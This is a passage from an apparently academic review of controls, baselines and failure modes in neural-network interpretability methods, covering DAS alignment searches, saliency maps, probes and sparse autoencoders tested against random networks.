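Arora and colleagues also tracked two grammatical tasks over the training of Pythia-1B. Using DAS, they found causal effects at every stage, even in the newly initialised model. These effects were larger than those found with probing, but the two methods largely agreed on which parts of the sentence mattered most in each layer. The location of the strongest DAS effects may therefore be more trustworthy than their size.

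### When the representation affects the control

Control tasks are meant to measure what a method can learn by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected that the results of these tasks also depend on the representation. They compared two kinds of probe with prompting, which trains vectors placed before the text so that a frozen GPT-2 names the right tag. They tested all three methods on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

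| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting looks the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity on the trained model, but the best when compared with its results on the random model, because it learned almost nothing from that model. For comparison, always choosing the most common real tag would have scored 12.6%. All three methods also did worse on the random tags when the model was random, so accuracy on the control task doesn't depend only on the method.

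Selectivity is still useful despite these results, because the two controls measure different things. The random tags measure how much a method can memorise with the help of a trained model, which makes words easy to recognise, whereas the random model measures how much the method can learn without that help. Prompting needs the trained model, but can memorise a lot when it has one.

The objection is stronger when researchers compare layers or models. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate but more selective than probes on the first, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. In CausalGym, DAS's selectivity fell from 3.96 in the 410M model to 2.48 in the 6.9B model, while task accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. The larger model's wider layers may just give DAS more ways to steer it towards arbitrary words. It seems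 unlikely that the larger model relies less on grammar.

### Shuffles that keep the structure

Shuffling the real labels is another way to make them arbitrary, but a careless shuffle also removes patterns that a method could use without finding the variable. The control score is then too low.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a language model reason step by step and copied its activations at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if copying it led to the right answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. Recovering activations are more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating a token's position.

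The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position in different chains of reasoning. This kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions succeeded there. In a second control, they gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, for which chance is 0.50. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.55 for the shuffled labels and 0.62 for the random label per position. Shuffling all labels freely would have put the control near 0.50.

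The average combines tasks with very different results. On multistep arithmetic, the real probe scored 0.88 and the shuffled control 0.70, so position explains much of the result. On a navigation task, the real probe scored 0.89 and the control only 0.55. A free shuffle would have made the two results look equally strong.

The shuffle preserves the success rate at each position but not for each question. If some questions have many more recovering activations than others, the probe may partly detect easy questions, and the control won't reveal this. A stricter shuffle would preserve both rates. Mehrafarin and Konstas also gave each control probe the regularisation strength they had tuned for the real one, which may have put the controls at a slight disadvantage.

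Some tasks have a label for each token, and the order of the labels matters. In Jiang's bracket task, the depth changes by exactly one at each step. Shuffling labels between inputs separately at each position could put a depth of 5 right after a depth of 2, and a method that uses neighbouring tokens might fail only because such sequences are impossible. Swapping whole label sequences between inputs of the same length avoids this problem.

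A label shuffle for interchange interventions has to preserve the share of swaps that change the answer. For bracket identity, this share is 38% when amounts are drawn uniformly. Shuffling the labels among all pairs raises it to about 50%, which lowers the floor from 0.58 to 0.50 at Alpaca's accuracy. A swap that does nothing would then appear to have a selectivity of 0.08. Shuffling only among pairs whose bases have the same correct answer keeps the share at 38% and removes this false selectivity.

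To test whether the search can create a rule-based connection, a shuffled control also needs labels that follow an arbitrary rule, as the "dog" and "give" labels do. If the labels follow no rule, the search can only memorise its training pairs, and it will score at the floor on new ones.

The table lists these controls along with random networks and control causal models. For each one, the last column gives a possible explanation for a high score on the real task. That explanation becomes unlikely if the control scores much lower.

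| Control | What it holds fixed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | Network, causal model, site, subspace size, test pairs | Most swaps leave the right answer unchanged |
| Random subspace, for deletions | Network, task, number of dimensions and, if matched, variance | Any deletion of that size does as much damage |
| Irrelevant site | Network, causal model, kind of alignment map, training budget | The search can create the variable wherever a swap affects the answer |
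| Arbitrary output words | Network, site, classes of input, training budget | The search can connect the classes to any output |
| Random label per word or position | Representation, kind of probe, set of labels | The probe recognises words or positions and memorises their labels |
| Labels shuffled within positions | Representation, kind of probe, success rate at each position | The probe relies on position alone |
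| Randomised network | Architecture, causal model, data, search | The search needs nothing that the network learned |
| Control causal model | Network, site, kind of alignment map, training budget | The search can fit any algorithm that solves the task |

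## Networks with a known algorithm, and what a passed control leaves open

A search that is too weak to find anything would pass every negative control. Researchers therefore also need positive controls, which require networks known to compute a particular algorithm.

### How to make a network with a known algorithm

The most direct way to build a network with a known algorithm is to choose every weight by hand, as Geiger did for hierarchical equality. But nobody can write a large network this way, and a search that works on eight neatly organized neurons may fail on 4,096 that are less organized.

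A compiler can handle longer algorithms. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler decides where each of the program's variables goes, so the correct alignment is known in advance. But compiled weights look very different from trained weights.

The third way is to train the network with interchange interventions, a method Geiger and colleagues published in 2022. It fixes the alignment and trains the network, whereas DAS trains an alignment map for a frozen network.

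1. The researcher assigns each variable of the causal model to a fixed group of neurons in one layer.
2. A program swaps those neurons between a base and a source input, and the causal model supplies the correct answer.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until the network gives that answer. Some examples contain no swap, so that the network also learns the ordinary task.

The result is a trained network with a known alignment. However, the training only ensures that swapping these neurons has the right effect, so they may still contain other information about the input.

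### Two algorithms for one formula

Sutter and colleagues used this method to test whether alignment maps can tell two algorithms apart. The input is six objects in three pairs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for whether the first, second and third pair match, the correct answer is

$$(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)\;=\;b\wedge(a\vee c).$$

The causal models And-Or-And and And-Or always give the same output, by the distributive law of logic, but they use different intermediate variables. And-Or-And has the variables $a\wedge b$ and $b\wedge c$, and outputs "true" if either is true. And-Or has the variables $b$ and $a\vee c$, and outputs "true" if both are true.

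The researchers trained one network to use And-Or-And, with 12 second-layer neurons for each variable, and another to use And-Or. Both answered more than 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly. The researchers then froze each network and searched it for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

| Network trained to use | Alignment map | And-Or-And | And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
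| And-Or-And | identity or rotation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | non-linear | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or | identity or rotation | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the two simpler maps, the correct algorithm scores about 1.00 and the wrong one clearly less. We should expect this because each algorithm discards information that the other needs. For example, two bases can both have a second pair that doesn't match, while the first pair matches in one and no pair matches in the other. Both conjunctions are false in both bases, so a layer that holds only the conjunctions is the same for both. But And-Or gives different answers for them after a swap that makes $b$ true, so no swap can produce the right answer for both.

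The wrong algorithm's scores also help in judging scores on other networks. Sutter and colleagues chose examples where half of the swaps should change the answer, so a swap with no effect scores 0.50. A researcher who found an IIA of 0.75 in an unfamiliar network might report partial support for the causal model, but here a network trained to use a different algorithm produced the same score.

The non-linear map fails as a test because it finds both algorithms in both networks, probably by using traces of the individual objects that remain in the second layer. A random-model baseline would have revealed this problem, since non-linear maps often scored above 0.80 on untrained networks for the same task.

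This positive control favours simple maps, though, because the training put each variable in its own neurons, where the identity map and the rotation are bound to find it. The experiment therefore can't show how often a rotation misses a variable that a network stores in some other form. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this happens in a network they trained in the ordinary way. Rotations gave And-Or the higher score there, but they suggest that the network may use And-Or-And in a non-linear form. They could test rotations on such a case by fixing a non-linear map instead of the identity during interchange training, then checking whether DAS misses the variables.

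### Several algorithms with perfect scores

Even a method that passes its positive and negative controls may find more than one algorithm in the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched small networks to measure how often this happens. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

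There are 56 ways to write "exclusive or" using "and", "or" and "not" as a formula that fits the network's depth. The researchers first chose two of these formulas as algorithms and tried every assignment of their variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of exactly 1, including some for each algorithm.

The researchers also started from the network and looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still compute the right answer when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Altogether, this small network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the usual criteria.

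As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

Some of these explanations can be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but if a neuron in the second layer copies one in the first, both alignments are right. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both reach an IIA of 1. But the test was easy to pass, because the network has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and these make 16 kinds of base–source pair. An alignment needs to get only those 16 right for each variable it swaps, and the search had many alignments to try.

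Harder tests may leave fewer candidates. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. In the distributive-law experiment, where the inputs were vectors of real numbers, rotations clearly separated the two algorithms. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. That result concerns circuits rather than alignments, so it doesn't show how many causal models DAS could fit to a language model.

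A random-model baseline can't detect this problem because it tests one causal model on two networks, and the problem is that two causal models fit the same network. The search could score 0.50 on every random network and still reach 1.00 for both algorithms on the trained one. A control causal model can expose the ambiguity, but only if the researcher thinks of the right rival model. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because simplicity could not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

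### Dormant pathways

Even with the right causal model, the search may pick a part of the network that plays no role in the computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a hand-written network that simply outputs its input. It has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it took any other value.

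Suppose the base is 3 and the source is 7. Swapping the third unit makes the output 7, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units also makes it 7. The base activations are (3, 0, 3) and the source activations are (7, 0, 7). They differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, which gives (5, 2, 3). The first unit has no effect on the output, but the swap uses its value to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive. The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

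Parasite features, such as the one that tied verbs to gender, rely on the same geometry, but their steering direction is already in use.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small, using the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Earlier research had found that attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal. A block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing. A matrix compresses the block's activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later in the model.

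The researchers used DAS to find a single direction in this block that carries the name position. They also searched for one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and how often the answer changed. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

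| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction inside the block removes almost half of the preference, although swapping the whole block doesn't reduce it. Most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is left out, even though swapping that part alone does nothing. So the effect depends on combining the direction's two parts, as in the small network. After a similar split of the residual-stream direction, swapping the remaining part still reduced the preference by 127.5%, which suggests that the model does use that direction.

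The direction in the neuron block would not have misled a researcher using IIA, however, since it changed only 4.2% of answers when it should have changed all of them. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. That is a good reason to measure preferences as well as answers, but because the example relies on preferences, it is weaker evidence against a published IIA close to 1.

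Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of its arguments is that DAS explanations remain useful because they still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to control the model, but it doesn't support the claim that the neuron block stores the name position, which is the kind of claim researchers usually want an alignment to establish.

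A separate difficulty is that the small network doesn't determine which direction is the real one. If $w_1=(1,0,1)$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $w_2=(0,2,1)$ the weights out of them, swapping along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the output by

$$(w_1\cdot v)(w_2\cdot v)(x'-x),$$

where $x'$ is the source. Any direction for which the product of the two brackets is 1 gives a perfect swap, and there are infinitely many of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden layer gives the diagonal the role of the third unit. One could then say that the diagonal carries the input, while the other directions carry two more copies that cancel out.

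They answer that a real model can't be redescribed this way, because the rotation would have to mix the neuron block with the residual stream, which are separate components. They also argue that such a direction probably exists in every neuron block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they find it implausible that all of these blocks contain cancelling copies of the signal. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a model's division into components reflects how it computes or is just one convenient way to write down the weights.

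A random-model baseline would probably miss a dormant pathway. A random network has disconnected directions too, but it lacks the trained attention heads that turn a small push in layer 8 into a different name, so the search would score low on the random network and still find the misleading direction in the trained one. A more direct test is to remove the disconnected part and repeat the swap. Running the search on other neuron blocks that seem uninvolved in the task would also help, because similar success in all of them would suggest that the search can find a misleading direction in almost any block.

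### Activations the network never produces

The diagonal swap in the small network produced the activations (5, 2, 3), which no input can produce, because the second unit is always zero and the other two are always equal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that interventions often produce activations unlike a network's normal ones. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also compared normal and altered activations for three interpretability methods, including a version of DAS on the price task. In each case, the altered activations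 were further from the normal ones than two samples of normal activations were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. Swapping only the third unit of the small network also gives a state that no input can produce, (3, 0, 7). But the mismatch is in the first unit, which no later computation uses, so it can't affect the output.

An intervention is harmful when it activates parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a circuit that adds three units to get a score, where a positive score means class A. The third unit stays at zero for all normal inputs. They calculated the average difference between the activations of the two classes and added it to two class B examples. Both became class A, so the intervention looked completely successful. But in one of them the whole score came from the third unit, so the intervention had changed the answer through a route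 that the circuit never uses for class A.

Such a route can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to the circuit. At low context values, the circuit still classified the altered example as A. Between 0.75 and 1, it assigned the example to the third class, which it would not have done for any normal input at those values. A test set with only low context values would have shown a perfect result. Researchers should therefore repeat their swaps in varied contexts, but no test set can cover every context.

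The proposed remedy adds a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the DAS training objective. For each swap, the researcher averages the activations from normal inputs that already have the variable values the swap is meant to produce. This loss penalises the distance between the swapped activations and that average, which steers the search towards alignments whose swaps produce realistic activations.

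The small network shows why this could work. Three swaps all change its output from 3 to 7, but the resulting activations lie at different distances from (7, 0, 7), the activations that an input of 7 produces.

| Direction swapped | Activations after the swap | Output | Squared distance from (7, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (3, 0, 7) | 7 | 16 |
| Diagonal of first and second units | (5, 2, 3) | 7 | 24 |
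| Diagonal of first and third units | (7, 0, 7) | 7 | 0 |

These directions all have the same IIA. The extra term rules out the misleading diagonal and favors the direction that moves both copies of the input together. It favors that direction even over the third unit alone, although the first unit has no effect on the output. The remedy therefore finds swaps that imitate a normal input, and these may involve more of the layer than the part that carries the signal.

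On the price task, a small weight on the extra term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the term that measures only the dimensions assigned to variables, using artificial data with ten classes. Training on this term alone reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting alignments worked better on classes they had not been trained on. This is encouraging, but the data were simple, and the researchers warn that a hidden route may still be active even when divergence is lower.

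They also suggest moving altered activations back to the region between the normal ones. In their circuit, this cancels both changes of class, including the one that used a normal unit. Both altered examples move to the midpoint of the two normal class A examples, where the circuit's score is zero. So a network may behave abnormally even at a point between two normal activations.

A random-model baseline doesn't detect whether swapped activations diverge from normal ones, because it compares only scores. The trained network may have a hidden route that the random one lacks, and the low baseline would then make the misleading result look more convincing. The researcher has to measure the distance between swapped and normal activations directly, or check whether normally silent units become active.

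### Averages that hide failures

A single IIA can hide inputs on which an alignment fails. The graph of interchangeable inputs in *Bucketing the Good Apples* can locate them. The researchers left out the inputs that the model got wrong and looked for groups in which at least 98% of pairs were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the division is probably not an accident of the sample.

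The first test was a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$, where each of the three statements is true half the time. DAS aligned the final answer with an early site at an IIA of about 0.78. The graph divided the inputs into two groups according to whether $o_1\wedge o_2$ was true. Swaps worked well within each group and badly between them, which suggests that the site holds $o_3$ rather than the answer.

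A short calculation supports this interpretation. If the site holds only $o_3$, the network's answer after a swap combines $o_3$ from the source with $o_1\wedge o_2$ from the base. When the source's $o_3$ is true, which happens half the time, the answer is "true", as predicted. Otherwise the answer is right only if $o_1\wedge o_2$ has the same value in both inputs. This conjunction is true a quarter of the time, so the expected IIA is

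$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac34\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\right]\approx 0.81.$$

An IIA of 0.78 is therefore about what a site would score if it held one ingredient of the answer perfectly and nothing else.

Repeating the procedure on $o_1\wedge o_2$ identified a site for $o_1$. The researchers concluded that the model computes $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$ and not the equivalent $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$. Comparing scores for the second formula's variables at the same sites would test this conclusion most directly.

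In a second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as one about who filled a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. In the causal model, Gemma looks up the statement by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The inputs where the causal model worked were mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used Gemma's internal features selected inputs on which IIA was 98%, so the causal model seems accurate for part of the task and wrong for the rest.

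In the third test, the researchers tried to isolate Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the language spoken in a city, and reached an IIA of only 14.3%. The graph still contained groups with an IIA of about 98%, one dominated by English-speaking cities and another by Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a high IIA within these groups is weak evidence that the alignment represents language. The logic task has a similar weakness, because the answer is always "true" in the group where $o_1\wedge o_2$ is true.

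A random-model baseline would not reveal uneven performance, because it only supplies a second average. If the random network scored 0.50 in the logic task, the early site's 0.78 would easily pass the comparison, even though the site doesn't hold the variable the alignment assigned to it. It is more informative to compare each group's score with its score under a swap that does nothing, or to count only the pairs where the swap should change the answer.

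## What random networks revealed about saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers ran interpretability methods on random networks years before DAS existed. The methods they tested use no causal model, so there are no counterfactual answers to check. They produce a picture, a classifier's accuracy or a list of features, and someone has to decide whether the result counts as an explanation. Random networks often gave results that looked as good as those from trained networks, for reasons that differ by method.

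### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied two tests to this method and several variants.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The first randomised an image classifier's weights from the top layer down, one block at a time, and compared each new map with the original. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct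 labels, it can't explain how the correctly trained network connects images with labels.

| Method | What it computes | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in the class score per pixel | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | gradient for the features in the last convolutional layer | map changes | map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | gradient, or an average of gradients, times the pixel values | outline remains, signs change | outline remains, signs change |
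| Guided backpropagation | gradient without the negative values met on the way back | map stays the same | map changes but still looks plausible |

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. For the methods that multiply by pixel values, the result depended on the measure. After the researchers randomised several blocks, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in the map. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high if they ignored the sign of each value. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the map no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer.

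The outline remains because it comes from the image. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product of gradient and pixel value is 0 there for any gradient, and even a gradient of pure noise would give a digit-shaped map.

The problem with guided backpropagation is that its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a simple convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and found that its saliency maps mostly capture edges.

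Later work found that the choice of images affects the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version, so the result didn't favor either method.

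When an image contains only one object, a saliency map has little else to highlight, so it is less surprising that trained and random networks produce similar maps. When the image contained more than one object, guided backpropagation's maps did depend on what the network had learned. The method's failure in 2018 is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed.

### Probes on random encoders

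Besides measuring selectivity, researchers can run a probe on a random network to see how much it can read before any training.

In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten probing tasks that test for simple linguistic properties in the output of sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this work as an early example of probes recovering information from randomised embeddings with high accuracy.

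*No Training Required* (2019) used the same tasks to test which properties a random encoder preserves. Its encoders start from pretrained word vectors and use random weights to combine them into 4,096 numbers. The simplest multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results, which discards word order. Random encoders were very competitive with trained ones on tasks that mostly require detecting certain words, such as identifying the tense of the main verb or whether its subject is singular or plural.

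We should expect this because the word vectors for "walk" and "walked" already differ. A random matrix with thousands of rows preserves that difference, and a probe can recover it. High accuracy on tense is therefore weak evidence of what a trained encoder has learned to do with a sentence.

On many of the other tasks, the encoder that ignored word order did much worse than recurrent networks, which read words in order. It often did no better than always giving the most common answer. A recurrent network's final state depends on word order even if its weights are random, so its architecture can carry information that pooling loses. To measure what training adds on such a task, researchers need a random network with the same architecture as the trained one, because a random bag of words would be too easy to beat.

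### What a sparse autoencoder does

Probes look for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features from a layer's activations. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation vector and $z$ is a much longer list of numbers called latents. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the few active latents to produce $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope that each latent then stands for one concept, such as legal terminology.

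Researchers judge the reconstruction by its explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than the average activation. To judge whether the latents are interpretable, they usually have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and write a description of it. A model then predicts from the description where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions gives an automatic interpretability score.

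### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of each. Some copies had the model's weights from before training, and others had newly drawn random weights, with or without the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed noise into the trained model in place of token embeddings. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, of which at most 32 could be active at a time.

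Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated a given latent. The scores for trained and randomised models were far closer to each other than to those for the noise control. Heap and colleagues show the overall results only as curves, but list individual latents from Pythia-6.9B. Sixteen latents from the trained model have AUROC values between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging 0.85. Latents from the early layers of the noise control score around 0.50, which is chance.

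Explained variance followed the same pattern. So did the results with dictionaries of other sizes and with ten times as much training text.

A random network can produce an interpretable latent. For example, one latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9B model is active on the word "trainers". The passages that activate it most strongly are about Asics shoes, training machines and people who train others. The untrained model hasn't learned to distinguish these meanings, but the word always enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers keep it recognisable. A description that mentions the word is therefore enough to predict where the latent is active.

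Heap and colleagues suspected that latents from trained models were more abstract, so they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using an entropy that is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token. In the trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, averaging about 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28 among the sixteen listed latents. In the randomised models, it was generally low and did not rise with depth.

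Entropy and interpretability together separate the three cases. Entropy alone can't identify a good latent, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. In the randomised models, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

The researchers offer two possible explanations for the high scores. The first is that text already consists of many sparse features, of which only a few occur at a time, and random layers preserve them. If the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ holds their directions, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

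$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

Only the directions of the features $z$ have changed, so an autoencoder can find them again. The second explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs, or create sparse structure where there was none.

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model computes. In the current version, Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't show that autoencoders learn something from training, not that they learn nothing. The entropy results support this narrower claim. The researchers also cite earlier work in which trained and random models did give different results, by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied board games.

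### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Another way to build a baseline is to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder, much as a random rotation replaces the trained one in DAS. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

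- A frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder fixes a random pattern of activation for each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

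Besides explained variance and interpretability, the evaluation covered sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as a programming language or a profession, from one or five latents. Causal editing involves changing latents to edit facts about cities in the RAVEL benchmark. The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, with about 160 active latents per token.

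| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current metrics can't confirm that features are meaningful.

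The word "match" is too strong, because no single baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. The paper's summary compares the trained autoencoder with the frozen decoder on probing but with the soft-frozen decoder on editing. In the paper's own significance tests, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing.

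The baselines that did best were also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. The baseline with a frozen encoder is therefore the proper control for these scores. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy was more impressive, at 0.64 compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will track a concept by chance.

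The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about directions too. Suppose $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is the direction of a real feature, perpendicular to $r$. The constraint allows the latent to move to

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder has practically no chance of containing an arbitrary feature exactly. That is correct, but a latent doesn't need an exact match to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the latent could still reach a similarity of 0.31. Editing then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

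The editing scores also need a reference point. RAVEL's score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.50. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the apparent tie there is uninformative. One baseline for Llama reconstructed nothing, with an explained variance of 0.000, but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder of the same type.

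Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder type called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its explained variance was about 0.67. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four types had an explained variance of 0.71.

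TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the other types failed at a task that could be solved. This is the study's clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. The result doesn't show which type works best on language models, where frozen versions of TopK also stayed competitive.

### The case for autoencoders

One objection to these results is that latents may be meaningful in groups even if single latents aren't. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate latents one at a time, so group-level meaning wouldn't justify the usual applications. They add that the best baseline trailed by only 3% to 8% when the classifier used five latents. But in Gemma's layer 12, the gap grew from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which gives the objection some support. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique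 of evaluation, not a verdict against autoencoders.

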